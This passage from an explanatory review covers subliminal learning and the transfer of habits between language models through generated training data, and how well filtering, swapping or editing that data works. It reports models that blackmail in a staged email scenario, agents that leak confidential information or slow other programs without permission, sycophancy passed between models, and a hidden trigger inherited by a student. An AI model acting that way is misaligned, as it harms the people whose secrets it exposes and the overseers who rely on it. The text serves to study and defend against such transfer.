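Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs on some input with respect to its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about εJd. If the student takes a gradient step with learning rate η to reduce this difference, its weights change by

Δθ_S = ηε · JᵀJd.

The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

d · Δθ_S = ηε · ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0.

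Because a squared length cannot be negative, the student's loss on the teacher's objective stays the same or falls, to first order, even if the input has nothing to do with owls. The overlap is zero only when the teacher's new trait does not change its outputs on that input.

The shared initial weights matter because J appears twice in the product. A student with different initial weights would have its own derivatives, J′, so the overlap d · J′ᵀJd could be positive or negative.

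The theorem covers only a single small training step by each model, whereas a real student takes hundreds or thousands, and it gives no lower limit on how much of the trait passes. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, so it does not directly apply to the owl teacher, which had only a prompt and the same weights as the student.

A small image classifier fits the assumptions better. Cloud and colleagues gave a network ten outputs for the ten digits and a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify handwritten digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student started from the same initial weights and learned to match only the teacher's extra outputs, on inputs unrelated to handwriting. It could then classify handwritten digits, although it had never trained on one. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains that this is possible because the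 extra outputs depend on the same inner layers as the digit outputs, so they change when the teacher learns to classify digits.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated this experiment 100 times, with random noise as the student's inputs. The students classified 55 per cent of digits correctly on average, where guessing would give 10 per cent, but single runs ranged from 26 to 76 per cent. The researchers also checked whether the overlap lasts beyond the first step, and found that the gradients for imitation and for reading digits pointed slightly the same way on 78 per cent of steps, with a mean cosine similarity of only 0.0075. When they removed the shared component from each of those steps, the student matched the extra outputs as well as before, but its accuracy fell to 10 per cent, which shows that a very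 small bias, repeated throughout training, produced nearly all of the transfer.

### A direct test with sycophancy

Vir and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Subliminal Corruption*, tried the number experiment with sycophancy. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2, the teacher, on replies that agreed with users' false statements, until it was sycophantic in over 90 per cent of test cases. They fine-tuned another copy on replies that corrected the user, and each student started as a duplicate of this corrective model. They prompted the teacher 10,000 times with "Generate a sequence of 20 random numbers", deleted sequences containing any of six numbers with bad associations, and trained students on between 100 and 8,000 of the rest.

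With about 250 sequences, the student's sycophancy rate rose by more than 50 points to roughly 94 per cent. With more data, it stayed within about ten points of that level. Vir and Bhatnagar describe this as a sharp threshold. They define the threshold as the smallest amount of data that makes the student at least 5 per cent more sycophantic than the original GPT-2, so a student that had only forgotten its corrective training would not cross it.

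The result is weaker evidence than the 94 per cent figure suggests. Vir and Bhatnagar used the twelve-layer version of GPT-2, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters, less than a fiftieth as many as OLMo 3 7B. It was never trained to follow instructions, so a copy fine-tuned on sycophantic replies might well add words to its numbers. Their filter, as described, looks for forbidden numbers and might miss those words, whereas Cloud and colleagues required a strict numerical format.

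The scoring is another weakness. A small text-similarity model classified replies as sycophantic or not. Such models often rate "that is right" and "that is not right" as close in meaning, and they also give scores to garbled replies. Fine-tuning on numbers did damage the students in general, lowering reasoning scores by about 25 per cent in all of them, including the controls trained on the original GPT-2's numbers.

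Vir and Bhatnagar also conclude that the sycophantic and control students changed in nearly the same way internally, which would make the sycophancy hard to find by inspecting weights. Their figures suggest a larger difference. Each student ended 40 to 45 units from its starting weights, and the two ended about 35 units apart, so the directions of their changes differ by roughly 50 degrees.

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) cites two further studies from 2026, by Madl and by Hu and colleagues, as demonstrations that sycophancy can pass subliminally. The 250-example threshold is best treated as a finding about one small model.

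### The trait as a direction in the activations

A prompt changes no weights, yet it can leave a trace in the teacher's numbers that training turns back into a preference in the student. To explain this, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the prompt acts much like steering, as if it added a fixed direction (a steering vector) to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns to apply a similar vector itself.

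To test this, they averaged activations h over many number prompts x and computed two differences:

v_teacher = mean of [h_original(trait prompt, x) − h_original(neutral prompt, x)]

v_student = mean of [h_student(neutral prompt, x) − h_original(neutral prompt, x)]

v_teacher is the shift caused by the prompt, and v_student is the shift caused by training. In Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, v_student became steadily more similar to v_teacher as training went on. In control students, trained on numbers from a teacher with a neutral prompt, the cosine similarity between the two shifts stayed at about 0.1.

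The two shifts might resemble each other without causing the preference, so the researchers intervened on both. They kept a cat-loving teacher's prompt but removed v_teacher from its activations while it generated the numbers. Students trained on these numbers acquired almost none of the preference, so the vector was largely necessary. They then removed the prompt and added v_teacher to the original model instead. The resulting numbers passed on the preference, so the vector was also largely sufficient. In a repeat with several training settings, these students named cats about 20 times as often as the original model.

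Adding v_student to the original model produced the preference without any training. Undoing the student's change along that direction removed more than half of the preference, but not all of it. Blank and colleagues conclude that the vector explains most of the effect and that something else may also contribute.

They propose that numbers can carry the vector because it has two kinds of effect. It makes the model talk about cats, and it slightly changes unrelated choices, such as which digit comes next. Filtering removes the references to cats but leaves the altered digits. The student can reproduce those digits by learning the vector, which also gives it the preference for cats. In support of this, adding v_teacher to the original model made the teacher's numbers easier to predict, by about a third as much as showing the model the cat prompt did. The effects on digits are arbitrary and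 differ between models, which would explain why a student with a different starting model doesn't pick up the preference.

The account also predicts which traits will pass. For 16 animals, the researchers measured how often the original model named the animal when they added that animal's v_teacher, and compared this with how strongly a trained student preferred the animal. The two were strongly correlated (ρ = 0.75). Steering had no effect for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, and none of these preferences passed to the student. Steering worked for peacocks, and the student showed no preference for them after two passes over the data but did after ten.

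On this account, a teacher should pass on its sycophancy if that sycophancy amounts to a strong steering vector. Vennemeyer and colleagues raised both sycophantic agreement and praise by steering. But a teacher told only that it was "extremely sycophantic" would presumably pass on very little, since that prompt had almost no effect in the OLMo 3 study by Blank and colleagues.

More complex traits do not fit the account as well. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer ordinary instructions that did not involve counting or spelling. A student trained on these answers improved its letter-counting accuracy from 27 to 60 per cent. The best single steering vector they found reached 49 per cent. It failed completely on counts larger than those in its training data, while the student got 11 per cent of these right. In another experiment, a teacher answered in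 French whenever the prompt contained a female name. Its students, trained only on numbers, did so for 23.5 per cent of such prompts and never for other prompts. A student can thus inherit a behaviour together with the condition that triggers it. A sycophantic teacher could therefore produce a student that gives in only to certain users or on certain subjects.

### Which numbers carry the signal

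In two earlier explanations, particular tokens carry the signal. Zur and colleagues proposed in 2025 that some tokens are entangled. A model's final layer has far fewer dimensions than its vocabulary has tokens, so it cannot adjust every token's probability independently. Raising the probability of "owl" may also raise that of an unrelated number such as "087". A teacher model that favors owls would then write "087" more often, and a student that learns to write "087" would become more likely to say "owl".

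Schrodi and colleagues tested this by leaving the entangled tokens out of training, and the student still picked up the preference. They pointed instead to divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different traits would write different numbers. At most positions, the prompt and the preceding numbers largely determine what comes next. But where several continuations are about equally likely, a slight preference for owls can decide which one the teacher writes. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), ignoring these positions in training removes most of the transfer.

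Divergence tokens and steering vectors are compatible explanations, since the vector could determine the choice at those positions. Entanglement is harder to reconcile with how the student uses its new preference. Blank and colleagues point out that a student that had simply become more likely to say "cat" should also say it when asked for its least favourite animal, but it never does.

A student may not acquire exactly its teacher's trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measured how teachers' preferences, such as one for the colour emerald, affected every possible answer by the student. Sometimes a related answer gained more than the one the teacher preferred. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) saw students choose the wolverine after training on outputs from teachers that preferred the wolf. Nobody has established whether one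 form of sycophancy in a teacher can likewise produce another in its student.

### Does the effect depend on the training method?

Much of the evidence comes from models trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little compute. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and adds a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. Their shared dimension, called the rank, limits the number of directions in which BA can shift the weights, a limit that full fine-tuning doesn't have.

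Blank and colleagues found subliminal learning in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models only with LoRA; full fine-tuning did not transfer the preference. Transfer also required an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter separately. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one step size for all parameters, so a few parameters with very large gradients overwhelmed the weak signal along the teacher's vector.

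Nief and colleagues went further and called the effect an artifact of LoRA. In their experiments, it was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared under full fine-tuning. But they reported that the effect occurred with SGD, and Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, found that neither LoRA nor Adam was essential. Morgulis and Hewitt gave the teacher a trained steering vector instead of a prompt. This passed on animal preferences in four models, whereas prompts worked in only one of them.

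*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, November 2026) largely explains the disagreement. Feng, Springer and colleagues noticed that Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate at every rank, although low ranks need a higher one. With the rate tuned for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest rank and fell steadily as the rank increased. After training on 25,800 sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat 87 per cent of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3 per cent of the time.

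With 500,000 different sequences, however, the preference passed strongly at every rank Feng and colleagues tried and under full fine-tuning. Training with SGD also passed on the trait when it used 100,000 different sequences, but not when it repeated 10,000 sequences over the same number of steps. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student with many adjustable weights can memorise each sequence when there are few, but that as the number grows, memorising becomes harder and adopting the teacher's trait becomes the simpler way to fit them all.

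Therefore, full fine-tuning does not protect a developer with a large dataset, and an auditor cannot judge a dataset without knowing how someone will train on it.

The effect also depends on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues used Qwen's standard system prompt when training a student on number sequences from a teacher model that preferred wolves. Tested with the same prompt, the student chose the wolf 50 per cent of the time. With no system prompt, it did so 13 per cent of the time, close to the original model's 9 per cent. The inherited preference depended largely on the word "Qwen" in the prompt.

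### Transfer within and between models

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tracked the trait through training in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*. They scored each reply by how much the teacher's trait prompt raises the reply's log-probability compared with neutral prompts, much as the OLMo 3 study scored preference pairs. Averaged over replies the teacher wrote, this score equals a KL divergence, so it cannot be negative. The teacher's data as a whole must therefore favour the trait or be neutral, although many individual replies have negative scores.

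A single example's score correlated only weakly with its immediate effect on the student, at 0.05 to 0.27. But when the researchers sorted the examples into ten groups by score and trained a student on each group for 200 steps, the group's average score correlated at 0.77 to 0.85 with how far the student had moved towards the trait. The weak effects of many examples added up, as they had in the digit experiment.

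Liu and colleagues then tested transfer between models. Each teacher that preferred owls generated 40,000 number sequences, and each student trained on the 10,000 to which it gave the highest scores. The table shows how often the students then chose the owl, in per cent.

| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.4 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.8 | 1.5 |
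| Gemma-3-12B | 2.1 | 0.8 | 29.3 |

Before training, the Qwen and Llama models chose the owl about 1 per cent of the time, so selecting the most favourable examples did little to help the trait cross between models. Malicious behaviour showed a similar pattern in Qwen. The student gave misaligned answers 45 per cent of the time after training on a Qwen teacher's numbers, but less than half a per cent of the time after training on another model's. In Llama the rate stayed below 1 per cent even with a Llama teacher, so a shared starting model does not guarantee transfer. Results also varied greatly between runs. In a separate experiment from the same study, Qwen students of a Qwen teacher that preferred owls chose the owl 31 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points.

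Liu and colleagues blocked most of the transfer by penalising the student whenever it moved too far along the trait direction. This reduced the owl preference in that experiment from 31 to 2 per cent and malicious answers from 30 to 6 per cent. The penalty hardly reduced Qwen's accuracy on the number task, but it lowered Llama's by about four points in the animal experiments. The developer has to know which trait to look for, as with the penalty that Fel and colleagues used against sycophancy in OLMo 3.

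A teacher and student from the same model family are not enough for transfer. Blank and colleagues trained five sizes of Qwen2.5 on numbers generated by a 7-billion-parameter teacher with a preference for cats. The 7-billion-parameter student named the cat 68 per cent of the time, up from 2 per cent. The rate rose by no more than one percentage point in any of the other four students, which ranged from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

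The student's lack of ability does not explain the failure of transfer between models either. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Nemotron model on the answers of their letter-counting Qwen teacher, and the student's accuracy stayed at about 9.5 per cent. When they trained the same model directly on letter counting, it reached 81 per cent.

### Where developers meet the shared-start condition

Given these results, hidden patterns of this kind are unlikely to pass on much in many common uses of a generator. Developers often distil a large model into a smaller one, and models of different sizes normally have separate initial weights. A developer who buys or downloads another company's outputs usually has a different starting model too. Other routes remain, as the Qwen preference pairs in OLMo 3 showed, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer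 between models is possible when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects.

The risk is greatest when a developer trains a model on the outputs of a sibling, a model fine-tuned from the same base. This happens when a company turns one base model into several specialists and combines their skills in a single student, as NVIDIA did. On-policy distillation also trains the student on the teacher's token probabilities, which hold more information than the text alone. In the experiment with French answers, Dubiński and colleagues needed 50 times as much data to pass on the behaviour through text as through probabilities, and even then the effect was weaker. However, Feng and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings extend to on-policy methods.

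Blank and colleagues compared the Instruct and Think versions of OLMo 3 7B, which share a base model but differ considerably in their later training. Steering vectors from either version made the other's number sequences easier to predict, though less so than its own. Blank and colleagues did not train one version on the other's outputs, so it is unknown how much of a trait would pass between them.

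Ordinary training data differ from these experiments in ways that could strengthen or weaken the effect. Dubiński and colleagues point out that production datasets are larger and more varied, and may include text related to the trait. A sycophantic generator would normally produce some openly sycophantic replies, which a student could learn to imitate. The generator's sycophancy is also likely to be milder than the owl preference of a model told to think about owls all the time. Nobody has measured how much sycophancy passes between current sibling models through otherwise ordinary data.

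Suppose a generator flatters users and shares the student's base model. Even if a developer deletes every flattering reply, the remaining answers about code or mathematics may still push the student towards flattery, and readers and classifiers may be unable to see why. Replacing those answers with ones from a model with a different base should close this route, but it would also bring in the new generator's visible habits.

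## Habits passed between production models at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google have both traced odd habits in their models to how they trained them. OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins. Google's Gemini models expressed doubt about the current date, sounded distressed when users told them they were wrong, and resorted to blackmail in a staged test. None of these habits is sycophancy or miscalibration, and neither company tested whether those faults pass between models in the same way. But the habits arose unintentionally in commercial training, unlike the preference for owls that Cloud and colleagues deliberately gave a model. In Google's experiments, the teacher and student had different starting weights, which makes subliminal learning an unlikely explanation.

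### OpenAI's goblins

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company first clearly saw the habit in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company was checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The increases did not seem alarming at the time.

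The habit grew stronger in GPT-5.4, and this time the company found where it was concentrated. ChatGPT users could choose from several personalities, each with its own system prompt. The "Nerdy" prompt instructed the model to be a playful mentor who undercuts pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. The average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as the average non-Nerdy response.

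OpenAI then compared responses that its models had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, some containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and others containing neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to responses with either word in 76.2 per cent of the datasets examined.

Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without it. If the rate tripled in Nerdy responses, for example, it roughly tripled in other responses too, from a much lower starting point.

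OpenAI describes a loop through which such a habit can build up:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded responses contain a verbal tic, such as "goblin".
3. The model uses the tic more often in its rollouts.
4. Developers put some of these rollouts into the data for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model trained on them uses the tic even more readily.

In the last two steps, an earlier model or checkpoint is the generator and passes the trait to its successor, the student. The successor's rollouts can then go into the next dataset. Once the tic is in the fine-tuning data, a student can learn it by imitation, even if the developers have since removed the reward for it.

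This would explain why GPT-5.5 had the habit even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking then fell. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. A search of its fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as similar tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

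OpenAI removed the reward from its training and filtered out data containing creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so the company added an instruction to the model's prompt in its coding app, Codex. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the instruction, which forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". People noticed the instruction when GPT-5.5 came out, and OpenAI published its explanation about a week later.

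The evidence is good for the first three steps of the loop and weaker for the last two. OpenAI measured the concentration in Nerdy responses, the reward's bias and the parallel rise with and without the prompt. However, that rise occurred during reinforcement learning, which can spread a rewarded habit from one kind of prompt to another within the same model, without any fine-tuning on generated text. For the fine-tuning steps, OpenAI found the words in the data and the habit in the model, but it reports no training run of GPT-5.5 without those examples, so their contribution is inferred. The faulty reward may also have affected GPT-5.5 directly, since training began before anyone knew about the problem. OpenAI has not published figures for later models that would show whether its filter worked.

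### How much supervised fine-tuning determines in Gemini

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, published in June 2026, reports the kind of controlled comparison that is missing from OpenAI's account. The company's interpretability team first measured how much of Gemini's behaviour is already in place after supervised fine-tuning. They gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only the fine-tuning from Gemini's own recipe, then compared them with the production models, whose training also includes later stages such as reinforcement learning.

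The tests included moral dilemmas, harmful requests, and harmless requests that look harmful. In a programming task, the model had to speed up an algorithm and could cheat the script that timed it. The team also ran the models on 50,000 anonymised user prompts and had judge models look for unwanted behaviour, but it warns that many of the detections were probably false. Across the tests, the fine-tuned models behaved much like the production models.

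The researchers had not expected this, and they do not claim that it holds for other companies' models or for future versions of Gemini. One reader of the post suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety might be ineffective, and that the tests might miss what it does change. Another asked how the models would score with pretraining alone. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the behaviour comes from fine-tuning. The pattern does not hold for OLMo 3, whose sycophancy under pushback rose mostly during preference training.

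If fine-tuning largely determines how a model behaves, the choice of model to write the fine-tuning responses may have lasting effects. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, list this study and its sequel as part of an effort to bring alignment research into the production of Gemini.

### Four sets of responses to the same prompts

In the sequel, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, also from June 2026, Google DeepMind found that deleting the training responses that show a bad habit, a common way developers try to remove it, frequently works poorly. To find out why, the team studied three traits that Gemini 3 Flash shows after supervised fine-tuning alone and that other models lack.

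The first is date confusion. The researchers gave the model 800 prompts asking for summaries of documents dated 2026, and a judge model counted how often the model expressed doubt that the year was 2026. The second is negative emotion. The researchers repeatedly told the model that it was wrong, and the judge rated the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10. This set-up resembles a test for sycophancy, but the score depends on how upset the model sounds, not on whether it changes its answer. The third is blackmail, tested with a modified version of an Anthropic scenario in which an AI agent reads a company's email and finds an affair that it could use as leverage. The team calls this scenario highly contrived.

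The researchers then compared Gemini's training with that of OLMo 3, which does not produce the traits. They drew 10,000 prompts at random from OLMo 3's fine-tuning data and prepared four sets of responses:

- the official OLMo responses, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1;
- responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro;
- responses from Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot;
- responses from GLM 5.1, a newer version of the model that NVIDIA used for its conversations.

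They trained a separate copy of the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on each of the four sets. The student and the prompts were the same each time, so any difference between the resulting models must have come from the responses or from chance variation between training runs.

Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the responses and disappeared when the student trained on the official OLMo responses. The students of Kimi and GLM also scored higher where their teacher scored higher. However, the students scored below their teachers on date confusion and above them on blackmail, so they did not simply copy their teachers' rates.

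Google DeepMind started with seven reasons why a trait might survive filtering. The table shows the experimental evidence on each reason for date confusion and blackmail.

| Possible reason | Does it fit? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining fixes the trait, whatever data come later | No: a change of responses removed it |
| The prompts do not cover the tested situation, so the model falls back on pretraining | No: the same prompts gave different results |
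| Some prompts distort the model's behaviour, whatever the response | No, for the same reason |
| Subliminal learning | Unlikely: Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash have different initial weights |
| The model learns that it is Gemini and acts as pretraining texts describe Gemini | Unlikely in a simple form: the three traits behave differently |
| The responses suggest an assistant character that also has the trait | Possible |
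| Mild examples of the trait escape the filter | Possible |

The explanation in terms of character comes from the persona selection model, a theory that training shifts a model towards whichever assistant character best fits all the data it has seen. Gemini's answers about algebra or code might make a certain character more likely, and that character might also doubt the date. If so, deleting the answers about dates would leave most of the evidence for the character in place.

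The team randomly mixed Gemini's responses with the official OLMo responses in varying proportions to test whether a few examples were responsible. Date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini responses. Blackmail rose less regularly, and a smaller share seemed to be enough to produce it. Google DeepMind treats the smooth rise as mild evidence for explanations based on character, though many slightly faulty examples would probably produce it too.

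### Deleting responses and swapping them

The most useful experiment compared two ways of dealing with suspect examples. From 10,000 prompts, a judge model picked out 734 where the Gemini or the OLMo response mentioned a date, and 540 where either response involved roleplay. The researchers either deleted these prompts (filtering) or kept them and replaced one teacher's responses with the other's (swapping). The four training runs for the date prompts had these results:

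| Responses to the 734 date prompts | Responses to the other 9,266 | Date confusion in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | OLMo | Present |
| OLMo | Gemini | Absent |
| Deleted | Gemini | Almost unchanged: still present |
| Deleted | OLMo | Almost unchanged: still absent |

Blackmail followed the same pattern with the 540 roleplay prompts. Controlling 5 to 7 per cent of the responses was therefore enough to switch each trait on or off, but deleting those responses had almost no effect.

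A simple weighted average makes this less puzzling. Let a be the share of Gemini responses among the date prompts and b the share among all the others. Suppose that a student facing a question about a date relies mostly on the training examples that resemble it, with weight w:

date confusion ∝ w·a + (1 − w)·b.

For example, if w = 0.8, Gemini's responses to the date prompts alone produce 80 per cent of the full effect. Replacing them with OLMo's responses, while keeping Gemini's everywhere else, reduces the effect to 20 per cent. Under random mixing, a and b are equal, so the effect is proportional to Gemini's share, as the team observed. But if the developer deletes the date prompts, the student trains only on the other examples, which then receive all the weight. Those examples all come from Gemini, so the effect stays at 100 per cent.

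The team did not fit such a formula. The formula assumes that Gemini's responses on other subjects also push a student towards doubting the date. The experiments suggest that they do, but the formula does not explain why, and Google DeepMind does not know which features of the text are responsible.

Blackmail fits the formula less well because nearly every subset of the data that the researchers tried changed its rate. In one run they used Gemini's responses for only 89 prompts, less than 1 per cent of the data, and blackmail still increased. These prompts came from a safety dataset, and at least one of the two teachers had refused each of them. The researchers think that Gemini blackmails because it readily plays a role, and that a student which picks up this readiness will play the blackmailer too. On this view, the student's blackmail comes from an inherited general tendency that is harmless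 in most of the training data.

Swapping has an advantage over deletion in this comparison because it not only removes examples that push the student towards the trait but also adds examples that push it away. The researchers acknowledge that this makes swapping an imperfect stand-in for filtering. As a remedy, swapping requires a second teacher without the trait and some idea of which prompts to give it. The choice of prompts is obvious for date confusion, but few people would think to look for blackmail in roleplay prompts.

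The results are preliminary. The researchers chose most of the subsets by guesswork, and judge models both sorted the prompts and scored the outcomes. OLMo 3 probably avoids blackmail because it is not capable enough to carry it out, so it is a weak example of a well-behaved model. But lack of ability does not fully explain the behavior of the Gemini student trained on OLMo's responses. That student noticed the opportunity for blackmail only slightly less often than the other students, but it was the least likely to take it after noticing.

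### Negative emotion, and a replication with open models

In Google's experiments, negative emotion fell when the researchers replaced Gemini's fine-tuning prompts with OLMo's, and after that it made little difference which model wrote the responses. Google DeepMind concludes that the trait depends on something specific to Gemini's prompts. Those prompts may not specify how a model should react to repeated criticism, or some of them may provoke frustrated responses that the student then imitates. Pretraining also seems to contribute, because OLMo showed much less negative emotion than Gemini 3 Flash when both were trained on OLMo data. The team had also tried deleting emotional examples from Gemini's own data, but milder behaviour of the same kind appeared instead.

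In July 2026, an independent researcher repeated parts of this work with open-weight models and found that negative emotion did pass from teacher to student. The teacher was Google's Gemma 3 27B, which tends to sound despondent under repeated criticism. It answered 20,000 prompts drawn from the same distribution as OLMo 3's fine-tuning data. The student was Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a pretrained model from Alibaba, so teacher and student had different starting weights.

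A judge model deleted all 1,011 responses that showed any negative emotion, but the student trained on the rest still scored 0.68 out of 10 on average. A stricter filter combined the verdicts of several judge passes and deleted 1,988 responses. This lowered the score only to 0.63, a difference within the variation between training runs. Of the additional responses deleted, 93 per cent were borderline cases that never scored above 2 out of 10.

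These scores are low, and most of the emotional replies were mild. But both students scored higher than a control student trained on responses from Llama 3.1 70B, so fine-tuning on another model's text does not by itself produce the effect. Longer replies did not explain the difference either. The researcher also tested whether the student had learned to identify itself as Gemma and was imitating behavior it associated with Gemma. When the researcher removed all training responses that mentioned Google, Gemma or related names, the student stopped identifying itself as Gemma but remained just as negative.

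The two studies differ on how much the teacher matters for this trait, possibly because of the choice of student. Google's student was a Gemini model with a fairly strong tendency towards negative emotion from pretraining, which may have hidden any contribution from the teacher.

For blackmail, the replication agreed closely with Google's result. The teacher, Gemma 4 31B, blackmailed in nearly every run of one version of the test. The student, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, did so in about 5 per cent of runs before training and 25.8 per cent afterwards. Deleting the 844 prompts related to roleplay, about 4 per cent of the data, left the rate at 26.2 per cent. Replacing the teacher's responses to those prompts with new ones from Qwen3.5-9B lowered the rate to 8.7 per cent. This removed about four fifths of the increase, although the student still blackmailed more often than Qwen3.5-9B, which did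 so in 2 per cent of runs.

Habits did not always transfer. Blackmail failed to pass from the same teacher to a Qwen student, although Chinese political censorship passed from a Qwen model to a Llama model. The successful blackmail experiment also differs from Google's in that Nemotron 3 Super had already been post-trained as an assistant.

### Editing a teacher's responses

Swapping discards everything the teacher wrote for the chosen prompts. Two experiments suggest that editing out only the fault, which keeps the rest of the teacher's work, is much less effective.

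*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) tested the effect of removing harmful steps from records of AI agents at work. Gemini 2.5 Flash generated about 1,000 of these records, each a series of calls to software tools. In some, the agent did something harmful, such as slowing down another program without permission to finish its own task. In a test where an agent can leak confidential information, the student model, Llama 3.3 70B, did so in 4.6 per cent of runs before training on these records and 24.9 per cent afterwards. When the student was trained instead on a version from which Gemini 2.5 Flash had removed the harmful steps, it leaked in 24.6 per cent of runs.

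Dixit also had Gemini write harmless records from the start, and the student trained on those leaked in 15.5 per cent of runs. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote harmless records for the same tasks, the figure was 11.0 per cent. Training on a public tool-use dataset from neither generator gave 7.3 per cent. So some of the increase appears after training on any such data. The rest depends on the generator's goal and, to a smaller extent, on which model it was.

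Nobody knows what remains in the records after the harmful steps are removed. It may be the choice and order of the tools, or the names and values that the generator filled in. The evidence is also narrow, because the experiment used one student model and its main test used a single prompt. The generator was also instructed to behave harmfully, whereas the developers did not ask for the habits found at OpenAI and Google.

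In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) show that a disposition can pass even through correct answers to ordinary exam questions. They fine-tuned two copies of a teacher model, Qwen3-32B, on 22 short scenarios, making one more willing to accept a risk of harm to people and the other less willing. Both copies remained about as capable as the original and about as likely to refuse harmful requests. The copies then answered science and technical questions, and the researchers kept only the questions that every version of the teacher had answered correctly. The training data contained no harmful requests and no refusals.

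The students then played an agent that had to choose between its business goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. Granite-4.1-8B, an IBM model, chose the safer action in 51.5 per cent of cases after learning from the cautious teacher and in 28.1 per cent after learning from the other teacher. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 58.7 and 31.0 per cent. The effect was weaker and less consistent when the teachers were versions of a Mistral model.

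As with number sequences, part of the signal was in divergence tokens, the positions where the two teachers would choose different words. These made up only about 2 per cent of positions and often involved ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". When Tang and Yen excluded them from training, the gap between the students of the two teachers shrank from 23.5 to 9.5 points for Granite and from 27.7 to 19.6 for Qwen. Excluding the same number of other positions made little difference. The signal also passed through on-policy distillation, which doesn't train students on the teacher's text. The students of the two teachers again differed significantly, by about 7 and 9 points.

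The researchers also had other models rewrite the teachers' responses before training. The difference between the students remained, and rewriting sometimes introduced another shift. A rewritten response presumably keeps much of the original's reasoning and order, whereas a swapped response is written by a model without access to the original. Having a second model rewrite a suspect teacher's answers may therefore give a developer less protection than having it answer the questions from scratch.

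Tang and Yen found that further training only partly corrected the students. Supervised fine-tuning on safety data made them less careful about harm, while preference training made them more careful. But after the same preference training, the student of the harm-accepting teacher still chose the safer action less often than the student of the unmodified Qwen3-32B.

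## Overconfidence learned from a teacher that sees the answer

A student model can become overconfident by copying a teacher that sees something the student will not have later, such as the solution to the problem. The student learns to sound as sure as the teacher without having the information that justified the teacher's confidence. In April 2026, researchers at Salesforce argued that on-policy self-distillation, a popular way of improving a model's skills, systematically has this effect, and they proposed a fix.

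### One model in two roles

On-policy distillation usually needs a separate teacher, such as the specialists that NVIDIA trained. In self-distillation, one model serves as both teacher and student, with the same weights, but only the teacher's prompt contains extra material, which researchers call privileged information (*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, 2026). This may be a checked solution, a demonstration, written feedback, a system prompt or earlier experience (*A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are*, 2026).

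In each training step, as in other on-policy distillation, the student writes a response y to the question x and the teacher supplies its own token probabilities. Here, however, the teacher's prompt also contains the extra material z. Training minimises

Σ_t KL( π(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π(· | x, z, y_<t) ),

where π is the model, t is a position in the response and y_<t is the part before it. With the student first and the teacher second, this is the reverse KL divergence, which mainly penalises the student for favouring tokens that the teacher considers unlikely. The step treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed and changes only the student's.

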